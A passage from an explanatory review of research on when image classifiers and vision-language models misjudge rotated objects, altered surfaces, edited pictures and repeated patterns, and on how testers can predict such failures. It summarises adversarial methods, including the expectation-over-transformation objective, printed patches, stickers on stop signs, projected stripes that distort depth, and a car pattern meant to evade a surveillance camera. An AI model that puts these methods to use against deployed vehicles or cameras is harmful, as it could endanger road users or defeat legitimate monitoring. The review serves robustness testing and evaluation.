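| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

A grid with 10-degree steps can therefore miss errors between neighbouring points. However, the starting poses were random ones that the network classified correctly, so it may tolerate larger turns from an ordinary upright view. The 83.2% accuracy on upright objects suggests this, because those views covered a full circle of yaw in 30-degree steps.

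Random sampling finds many errors but is less suited to getting a chosen wrong label. Ordinary graphics programs don't supply gradients, so the researchers estimated them by moving each quantity w slightly up and down and comparing the loss L of the two renders:

slope ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h

The gradient method requires the model's confidences but not its weights. For the 50 most common wrong labels of each object, it had a median success rate of 92%, compared with 78% for random search. Each search had 100 steps, but a step of the gradient method took 18 renders (two for each of nine numbers) while a step of random search took one, so the gap may partly reflect the extra renders. In a slightly different set-up, a renderer that supplied gradients directly succeeded only 32% of the time because its gradients were noisy.

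### Transfer and retraining

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether odd poses that fool one model fool others. Of the poses that Inception v3 misclassified with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. This is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects anyway. The wrong labels are more informative, because ResNet-50's errors matched Inception v3's label 27.7% of the time and AlexNet's did so 10.1% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

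The test on YOLOv3, an object detector that finds and labels each object in a picture, included a baseline for comparison. On 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception v3, but on only 19% of those that Inception v3 had confidently got right.

The researchers then trained AlexNet on ImageNet together with 1,300 odd poses of each of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of these objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven new objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to pick out the plain background and a few details of the 30 objects, which would not help it identify a different school bus.

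Later training methods have done better on new objects. *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) describes one that teaches a network to represent different rotations of an object similarly. Additional training on rendered objects raised the accuracy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, from 61.8% to 68.9%, and including rotations raised it to 76.5%. For ResNet-50, including rotations added only 3.5 points.

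Odd poses also cause errors outside the simulator. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception v3 had misclassified, then rendered similar objects in the same poses. The network misclassified 98.3% of the renders when the original photograph looked unlike those in ImageNet, but only about 55% when it looked like an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Something other than the pose must therefore have caused many of the ImageNet-like photographs to be misclassified.

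### Viewpoint tests on newer models

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on 51 kinds of object. Each question offered one right and one wrong label, so guessing would score 50%. Another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures, so the test is hard for similar networks.

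| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people, so a model can learn to name objects in these poses. But choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and the two labels give a vision-language model a hint about what to look for.

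More recent tests mostly measure whether models can judge a rotation or recognise a place from a new direction. In *RotBench* (2025), the leading commercial models almost always recognised when a picture was upright and usually when it was upside down, but had trouble telling a clockwise quarter-turn from an anticlockwise one. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that models can tell that an object has been turned but not by how much. Three open models answered "90 degrees" in 67% to 75% of cases, and that answer was right 12.9% of the time, close to the 11.1% expected by chance.

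*4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models recognise a place when the camera has moved around it. None of 14 open models scored above 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39% when the wrong options were close to the right one and 85% when they were farther away, so newer models can match viewpoints at least roughly.

The best vision-language models have thus become better at naming rotated objects, but they still have difficulty judging the rotation. A model can correctly name a tipped bus but misjudge how far it has tipped, so low scores on the newer tests don't mean that rotation would make the model misname objects.

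A search can also start from a single ordinary photograph. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for 3D changes to the photographed object that would mislead vision-language models, and they reproduced some of the results with real objects.

Camera position also affects how well robots perform. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), one robot-control model succeeded 28.4% of the time on simulated tasks seen from unfamiliar camera positions. A method designed for new viewpoints raised this to 38.4%.

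### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can also change an object's surface so that it fools a model in an ordinary pose. A pattern calculated for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this by optimising the pattern for many views at once. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for the altered surface x′ that maximises

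E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

Here x is the original surface, y is the chosen wrong label, and t is a random view of the object, including its rotation, distance and lighting. E is the average over such views. The first term rewards confidence in the wrong label. The second penalises visible changes to the surface, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The changes are measured in LAB, a colour scale on which equal distances look like roughly equal colour differences to people. In each step, the search samples a batch of views, averages their gradients and adjusts the surface.

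Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that Inception v3 was meant to label "rifle" and a baseball that it was meant to label "espresso". They photographed each one 100 times from different directions:

| Object | Chosen label | Other wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 classified the unaltered prints correctly every time. When it did not label the altered turtle "rifle", it often gave a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster", so the attacker could roughly predict the label even when the attack failed.

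The method requires white-box access and gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. For the printed objects, that range included every rotation but only a narrow band of distances. A wider range generally requires a more visible change to the surface. Success also depends on the object's shape and the chosen label. Across 200 simulated combinations of object and label, the average success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

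### Adversarial patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over photographs as well as views, which gave them a sticker that works in many different scenes. They searched for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A inserts the patch into photograph x at location l after applying a random rotation and change of size t. In one demonstration, VGG16 labelled a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

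"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the patch works because an ImageNet classifier must give each picture one label, even if the picture contains several things. The network therefore learns to name whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster worked much less well. If this explanation is right, a detector that labels each object separately should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

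The patch's success depended on its size. Patches built for four networks also fooled a fifth when they were large enough. The researchers also tested a printed patch on a phone app whose model they had no access to, and it fooled the app only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They advised users to keep the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

### Altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar average to stop signs, using real photographs taken from many positions as well as simulated changes. They attacked two classifiers that they had built themselves, one for American signs and one mainly for German signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and then filmed it from a car travelling at up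 to 20 miles an hour. The table gives the share of pictures that received the chosen speed-limit label:

| Change | Network | Still camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed cover for the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | American | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Four of the graffiti stickers' five failures happened at 5 feet, the closest distance. The researchers had also cropped every picture by hand to show the sign neatly. With random crops, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on the American network and 60% on the German one, although both networks still gave some wrong label at least 90% of the time.

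A car's software has to find a sign before it can classify it. These altered signs didn't fool the detectors in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but Eykholt and colleagues soon produced a version that worked against the detector YOLO. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car system on the road.

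Attacks were much less successful in a broader test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published methods for hiding stop signs and 25-mph speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between models.

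One likely reason is that once the system in these cars has read a sign, it stores the result until the car has passed the sign. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed every time the system could read it, whereas a false sign has to fool the system only once. If the system makes 20 independent readings, an attack with an 85% chance of working on each reading would hide the sign about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). An attack with only a 15% chance of making a false sign appear in each reading would succeed about 96% of the time.

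When the researchers recalculated earlier results with this memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. So the share of single pictures that fool a model does not reliably predict whether the car will miss the sign.

### Striped surfaces and patterned cars in 2026

Patterns can also mislead systems that measure distance. A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted between them:

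distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a shift of 50 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 60 pixels matches just as well, and the system may calculate 8.3 metres instead.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness that were published in September. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the error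 without any attacker. The team developed software changes to account for repeated patterns and tested them on a real vehicle. The announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often a striped surface causes a dangerous mistake.

A repeated pattern alone doesn't always fool a stereo depth model. In *DepthVanish* (2025), the model estimated the distance to a patch with a simple repeated pattern as 7.1 metres, when it was 7 metres away. Success also depends on the model. The patterned objects in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) transferred less well to RAFT-Stereo, which refines its estimate in several rounds.

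TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the security specialist Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising the car, which remains visible in the recording. Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective and that his system's patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried. These are the designer's own claims, and measuring a success rate would require repeated drives with and without the pattern, at the same distances and in the same light.

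*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of security research, cites studies of 3D objects designed to fool the detectors in self-driving cars, including detectors that use laser measurements.

### Which viewpoints are risky

A tester can flag unusual viewpoints as risky before querying a model. One way to find them is to check whether the training photographs include similar views. Alcorn and colleagues did this for some of the poses that fooled Inception v3, including poses of a school bus and a garbage truck, and found no close matches among the roughly 1,300 photographs in each object's class. Ollikka and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks do worst on objects rotated 90 degrees from their usual position, regardless of the axis of rotation.

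One model's errors help predict which rotated pictures other models will get wrong. The five classifiers that Ollikka and colleagues tested correctly classified 80.0% of the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, but only 54.2% of those it got wrong. A tester could therefore use one network's errors to choose poses for testing another.

The risk of misclassification also depends on the object. EfficientNet recognised six of the 51 objects in all 180 of their random poses. Inception v3 misclassified three footballs in only 4% to 5% of poses, which makes sense because a ball looks similar from every side, but it misclassified a volleyball in 47%.

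Predicting which wrong label a model will give is harder than predicting whether it will make an error. Together, the 30 objects in *Strike (with) a Pose* received 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The median object received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick because its legs resemble matchsticks, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the error. A tester still has to render views of a stretcher and query the model to find out which ones it will label "matchstick".

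## Finding and describing the kinds of scene a model gets wrong

A failure group is a set of images that fit a description, such as "dogs on snow", and that a model gets wrong much more often than average. To predict one, a tester has to write the description first and then show that the model has a high error rate on new images that fit it. Early research mostly collected photographs that a model had already got wrong instead.

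### Photographs that ResNet-50 misnamed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, the set of unedited photographs that ResNet-50 consistently gets wrong. For each of 200 ImageNet classes, they took these steps:

1. Download photographs that users of websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with the class.
2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if either network names any crop correctly or gives the right class more than 15% confidence.
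3. Keep at most 15 photographs for each pair of right and wrong labels, so that a few common confusions don't dominate.
4. Choose clear photographs of a single class by hand.

Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, the filter removed 89% because at least one network named them correctly or came fairly close. This left 8,925 after the second step, and the third step reduced them to 1,452. The researchers chose 80 of these for ImageNet-A and could have chosen hundreds more. ImageNet-A can't show how often a model fails on dragonflies, because the photographs that networks got right were removed.

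A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet photos of the same classes. Networks that had not been used to filter the images also misclassified most of them. ResNet-152 got 6.1% right, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, got 28.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described what seemed to go wrong. Networks confused digital clocks with keyboards and calculators. They also seemed to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. These descriptions are useful hypotheses, but the researchers wrote them after seeing the errors and did not collect new photographs, such as snow without shovels, to measure an error rate.

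### Photographs taken to a plan

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) decided what to photograph before any model was involved. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions. Each instruction combined one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object, which gives 600 combinations. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

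On those 113 classes, six ImageNet networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs, while people recognised about 95% of the objects. ResNet-152 got 29% right overall. It got 60% to 80% right on its best classes, such as plungers, safety pins and drills, but less than 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. Nobody had selected the photographs for being hard, so plates in random positions around the home are a kind of scene that ResNet-152 really does get wrong.

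It is less clear which of the three conditions caused the errors. For each class, Barbu and colleagues sorted the rooms from highest to lowest accuracy, then averaged the sorted results over all classes. The best and worst rooms differed by about 15 points, but sorting creates a gap even if the room makes no difference. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, and at 29% accuracy the standard error of a result from 40 photographs is about 7 points. The best and worst of four such results differ by about two standard errors on average, or about 15 points. The gap expected by chance is actually a little smaller because some classes are much easier than others, but chance could still explain most of the difference between rooms. By the same calculation, chance would explain about 10 of the 15 points observed between camera angles.

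### Current scores

Newer models do far better on both sets. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports results for models that, like CLIP, match images to texts and have had no specific training on ImageNet's classes:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base size | 76.2% | 45.1% | 70.7% |
| Perception Encoder, base size | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 83.5% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
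| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The ObjectNet column covers only the classes shared with ImageNet. The largest model scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people, so these photographs are no longer a failure group for the best models. Smaller models still fail on many of them. The two base-size models differ by only 2.2 points on ImageNet but by 17.3 on ImageNet-A, so accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on ImageNet-A.

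Some of the improvement could come from overlap with the training data, since ImageNet-A's photographs and these models' training images both came from public websites. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this problem and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet photograph so that others could search for copies in training sets.

### Texture and backgrounds

Someone who knows a model's training data can try to predict its errors. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training photographs, the model can learn to use the grass to recognize them. It should then often miss cows in places without grass and sometimes report a cow in an empty field.

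The same reasoning applies to surfaces. An elephant's skin identifies it almost as well as its outline does, so a network could do well in training while largely ignoring shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with pictures whose outline and texture came from different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture, and left out all other answers:

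shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50. The test can be used to predict both the kind of image that fools the network and the wrong label it will give. For example, a cat with elephant skin should usually be labelled an elephant. This explanation also fits a finding, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, that networks with no information about how the regions of a picture are arranged can still be competitive on ImageNet.

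However, a reliance on texture doesn't explain most errors on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks, which makes texture a poor clue to the class. The training made the networks much more resistant to computer-generated distortions. But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same method on ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points. It should have risen much more if reliance on texture were the main reason for ResNet-50's errors there.

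Changing one property of an image while keeping the rest tests such an explanation more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues changed only the colours of a photograph that a network had confidently labelled "banana", and the network then labelled it correctly. A single photograph can't establish a failure group, though, so the tester needs many images altered in the same way, together with the originals.

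### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on a set of altered pictures of familiar things. These models learn from huge amounts of text that dogs have four legs and that Adidas logos have three stripes. Vo and colleagues expected the models to repeat such facts even when a picture contradicted them, so they asked the models to count features such as legs and stripes in the altered pictures.

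The researchers had a language model list 100 well-known animal species. An image generator drew each one from the side and then added a leg. They inspected the results and kept 91 animals, of which 23 were birds with three legs and 68 were mammals with five. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. In a seventh task, one cell in a grid broke the pattern of the others. The set has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes.

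The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The researchers also wrote down in advance the wrong answer that they expected for each picture. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and later GPT-5:

| Altered subject | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos on cars and shoes | 6.1% | 15.0% |
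| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Grids with one unusual cell | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 48.5% |

The questions about the illusions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%. The five original models answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they gave the expected wrong answer 75.7% of the time. For the animals, 94.1% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after seeing a picture for two seconds.

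This is a full prediction because it specifies both the kind of image and the wrong answer. However, Vo and colleagues acknowledge that failures they had already observed helped them design the test, so the prediction was not made entirely in advance. Errors on game boards can also come either from what a model has learned about standard boards or from difficulty counting. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model may miscount that many regardless of what it has learned. The animal images separate these causes better because the model only has to count to five.

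Removing or substantially changing the background raised average accuracy over the seven tasks from 17.1% to 38.1% and reduced the share of expected wrong answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. The surroundings had apparently made the usual answer more likely. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while asking the models to rely only on what was visible raised it by just 1.9 points.

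### Where the extra leg gets lost

A model could miss the fifth leg because its image network doesn't encode it, or because the rest of the model doesn't use that information. Vo and colleagues investigated this with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's internal numbers without changing the network.

They used LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that passes the output of an image network through a connecting layer to a language model. With 5,598 pictures of mammals, they trained probes to tell four legs from five, and then tested them on 696 new pictures:

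| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the image network's output | 95.3% |
| Probe after the connecting layer | 91.2% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% |

For the five-legged animals, the model answered "four" 99.4% of the time. A probe of the image network scored 95.3%, where guessing would score 50%, which suggests that the image network registers the extra leg and that the fault lies later in the model. A probe of the language model's last layer scored 89.1%, so most of the information is still present there, but the model doesn't use it in its answer.

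The researchers probed only this small model, so the commercial models may fail for other reasons. The five-legged pictures had also been edited one extra time, and the probe, trained on thousands of examples, might have learned to detect traces of that editing instead of counting legs. It still scored 96.0% when the pictures were cropped to the legs, which rules out clues in the upper half of the picture but not traces around the added leg. On plain computer-drawn pictures of four or five rectangles, the probe scored 99.4% and the full model 65.5%. So the full model did better without a familiar animal, but it still often failed to use the information that the probe could read.

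### CounterCount and newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with more variety and mostly small numbers, so that difficulty with counting would matter less. Its 554 pairs of pictures cover 379 subjects in 17 categories. Each pair has a normal picture and an edited version, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Each question had four possible answers.

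Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on edited ones. The best result on edited pictures was 64.6%, by the open model Gemma-4-31B. People scored 98.9% on normal pictures and 97.5% on edited ones. These figures come from majority votes of 25 people per picture, and a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person.

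The prediction therefore held for new pictures and newer models, but the effect was much weaker than with the extra legs. The details were also hard to foresee:

- Accuracy on edited pictures was 20% for insects and similar animals, 29% for mythical creatures, 78% for flags and 82% for housing. In the earlier test by Vo and colleagues, altered flags had been among the hard cases.
- Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. All the animals with 2.1% accuracy in the earlier test had an added part.
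- In most of the open model families, larger models did better. Vo and colleagues had found that larger open models gave the expected wrong answer more often.

The two studies differ in their models, question formats and edit sizes, so none of these contrasts has one clear cause. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test. Turning it on for four models raised their accuracy on edited pictures by 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some images might have been altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted.

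*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) extends the idea beyond counting by comparing accuracy on original and altered images in five areas. GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93.2% to 15.1%, and 84.5% of its answers on the altered images matched the usual expectation. Its accuracy on medical images fell from 60.8% to 31.5%. On industrial images it rose from 72.6% to 85.1%, so images altered against expectation are not a failure group in every area. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on industrial images, however, fell from 77.7% to 67.3%.

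### Finding failure groups automatically

Vo and colleagues started from an idea about what models learn. A tester without such an idea can look for failure groups with software, usually in five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled images and collect its errors.
2. Turn each image into a vector with a network such as CLIP, and group errors with similar vectors.
3. Find words that describe each group, for instance by choosing the phrase whose vector is closest to the group's average.
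4. Collect or generate new images that fit the description, without looking at how the model classifies them.
5. Measure the model's error rate on the new images and compare it with the average for the same classes.

The last two steps are essential because a group of errors leaves out the similar images that the model got right. Suppose that a model gets 2,000 of 10,000 test photographs wrong, and the software finds 40 errors that all show dogs on snow. If the test set contains 200 photographs of dogs on snow and the model got the other 160 right, its error rate on them is 20%, the same as on the rest of the test set, so the group isn't evidence of a particular weakness with dogs on snow.

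*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) measured how well the first three steps work. Its software groups images by their vectors and the model's errors, then finds a phrase to match each group. The tests covered 1,235 cases with a known failure group, including photographs, medical images and recordings over time. The software found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. A model may therefore still have failure groups when such software finds none.

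*FailureAtlas* (2025) points to two weaknesses of this approach. The groups are often too mixed for any phrase to describe well, because a single vector combines the object, its colour, its surroundings and much else. The search is also limited to the images in the test set, so if the set has no photographs of dogs in fog, grouping the errors can't show whether the model fails on them.

*GH-ESD* (2025) starts by having a language model propose conditions that might cause errors, guided by descriptions of regions in the images. A vision-language model then checks which regions fit each proposal. Working with regions suits systems that locate several objects in one picture, where the problem may be a single half-hidden bicycle rather than the whole scene. To test the method, experts marked groups of failures among the real errors of several object detectors and one segmentation model, which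 outlines objects. The method can only find conditions that the language model proposes, but it doesn't need the errors to form a clear cluster already.

An image generator can supply new images for the fourth step, provided someone checks them. When Vo and colleagues prompted a generator for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. A tester who didn't check the images would have counted the correct answer "four" as an error. Photographs avoid this problem but cost more. Barbu and colleagues paid about 25 cents per photograph, at 10 dollars an hour and 1.5 minutes each. They discarded 48% of the photographs, so each usable one cost about 48 cents, not counting the time spent checking.

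### How many descriptions pass by luck

Software can easily propose dozens of descriptions, and some will seem to work by chance. Suppose that a tester tries 50 useless descriptions and accepts each one if its error rate is higher than average at the 5% significance level. Then

50 × 0.05 = 2.5

of them will pass on average, so a typical search yields two or three failure groups that don't exist. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

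One remedy is to retest every description that passed, using fresh images. Of the 2.5 useless ones, an average of 0.125 will pass a second test at the 5% level, or about one false group in every eight searches.

Another remedy is a stricter threshold. In Holm's method, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 50 descriptions, the smallest must be at most 0.05/50, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that is too large. This keeps the chance of even one false group to at most 5%. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a similar problem. The system proposes many additions to a model's prompt and keeps an addition only if its gain passes Holm's threshold on questions that were not used to write it.

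A stricter significance threshold requires more images. If the average error rate is 20% and the true rate for the group is 35%, the tester needs about 72 fresh images for a 90% chance of passing at the 5% level, and about 152 at 0.001, the first threshold in Holm's method. At the cost per photograph in *ObjectNet*, testing one description would cost about $35 or $73, respectively.

Chance also makes the worst result of any survey look worse than it is. In *CounterCount*, the category with insects had the lowest accuracy, 20%, compared with an overall average of 49.5%. The 554 pairs are split into 17 categories, an average of about 33 each. If all the categories were this size and equally hard, chance alone would still put the lowest at about 34%, and a smaller category could fall further. Since 20% is well below 34%, insects probably are harder than average, but new pictures of them would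 probably give a somewhat higher accuracy.

### Whether a group holds for the next model

Models of the same period often fail on the same kinds of image. The photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected with ResNet-50 also fooled most other networks of the time, and all 16 models in *CounterCount* did worse on edited pictures. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people scored 96.1% on 17 visual tasks such as counting connected shapes, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved only 9 of 85 problems. Knowing the task was therefore enough to predict that any of the six models would usually fail. But the models mostly solved different problems, so one model's results were little help in predicting which problems another would get right.

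Some groups of failures disappear over several generations of models, while others remain. GPT-5 raised accuracy on altered chess positions to 84.7%, from at most 44.1% for the five earlier models, but still got fewer than 5% of the altered animals right. A tester who treated "altered familiar things" as one group would have missed this difference. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) also compares successive versions of models. In one broad category of tasks, GPT-5 scored 42.4%, GPT-5.2 48.3%, GPT-5.4 57.6% and GPT-5.5 55.8%. Google's models improved faster, from 35.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

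The kinds of image a model gets wrong depend as much on its training as on its release date. Moondream-2B, a small model trained explicitly to count, was right on 74.4% of the animals with an extra leg, while much larger commercial models were close to zero. But it scored 0% on the grids with one unusual cell, where those models averaged 22.4%. Someone testing a new model should therefore take the descriptions of older models' failure groups and test each one again with new images.

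## How well people guess the model's mistakes

The simplest way to predict a model's mistakes would be to show people the pictures and ask them to guess its answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this on fooling images in eight experiments, reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Nguyen and colleagues had called their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which suggested that people would guess badly, but they hadn't tested this on anyone.

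### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone told online participants that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes with surprising results, and asked them to guess the label. Each experiment had 200 participants, except the last, which had 400.

The first experiment used 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Participants chose between AlexNet's label for an image and the label of a randomly picked image from the rest of the set. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to prefer the random label for only three images.

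Guessing the model's label could be easy for superficial reasons. AlexNet labelled one golden blob "bagel", for example, and the blob's colour alone rules out "pinwheel". The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the wrong option, which for the blob was "pretzel". Most participants still preferred the first choice more often than not, and the first choice was also the more popular option for 71% of the images.

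Next, participants saw all 48 labels at once. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. Another group did about equally well with the same images and labels when asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

The other experiments covered different kinds of adversarial image:

- **Static.** Participants saw eight images of evolved static. For each label, they looked at five real photographs of the class and picked the static image that fitted best. Every image got more correct matches than chance would give, and people improved over the eight trials.
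- **Digits.** An attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels in 100 handwritten digits, and LeNet misread them. Participants guessed which wrong digit it had seen.
- **Noise in a corner.** Inception v3 had mislabelled 22 photographs with a small patch of noise near the edge, for instance a daisy as a "jaguar". Participants chose between two labels, each with example photographs. The inventors of this attack had noticed that the patch sometimes looks like a miniature of the target class.
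- **3D objects.** Participants saw three views of objects with misleading surfaces, such as an orange that Inception v3 labelled "power drill", and again chose between two labels.

The share of participants who did better than chance ranged from 81% to 98% across the experiments. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be "a surprisingly reliable guide" to how machines classify and misclassify images. They suggested that people can tell whether an image only resembles a bagel or appears to show a real one, whereas a classifier has to pick the best label on its list in both cases.

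### How much agreement there was

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-analysed the data and objected to scoring by the share of participants who beat chance, because that share doesn't show how far they beat it.

With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly has a 1 in 48 chance of matching AlexNet on each image and will average one match. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. The probability of k matches by luck is

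C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no match, 37.2% for exactly one and 26.4% for two or more. A group of blindfolded participants would therefore score

26.4% + 37.2% / 2 = 45%

In the experiment, 88% of participants passed this test, so most did see something useful in the images. But passing takes very little skill. Someone who matches AlexNet on only one image in ten would pass about 98% of the time.

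Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which a participant's answer matched the network's. The table's fifth column adjusts this average for lucky guesses, using the formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). If people knew some answers for certain and guessed the rest, this is the share they would need to know to reach the observed average.

| Images | Options | Chance | Average agreement | Adjusted for guessing | People above chance |
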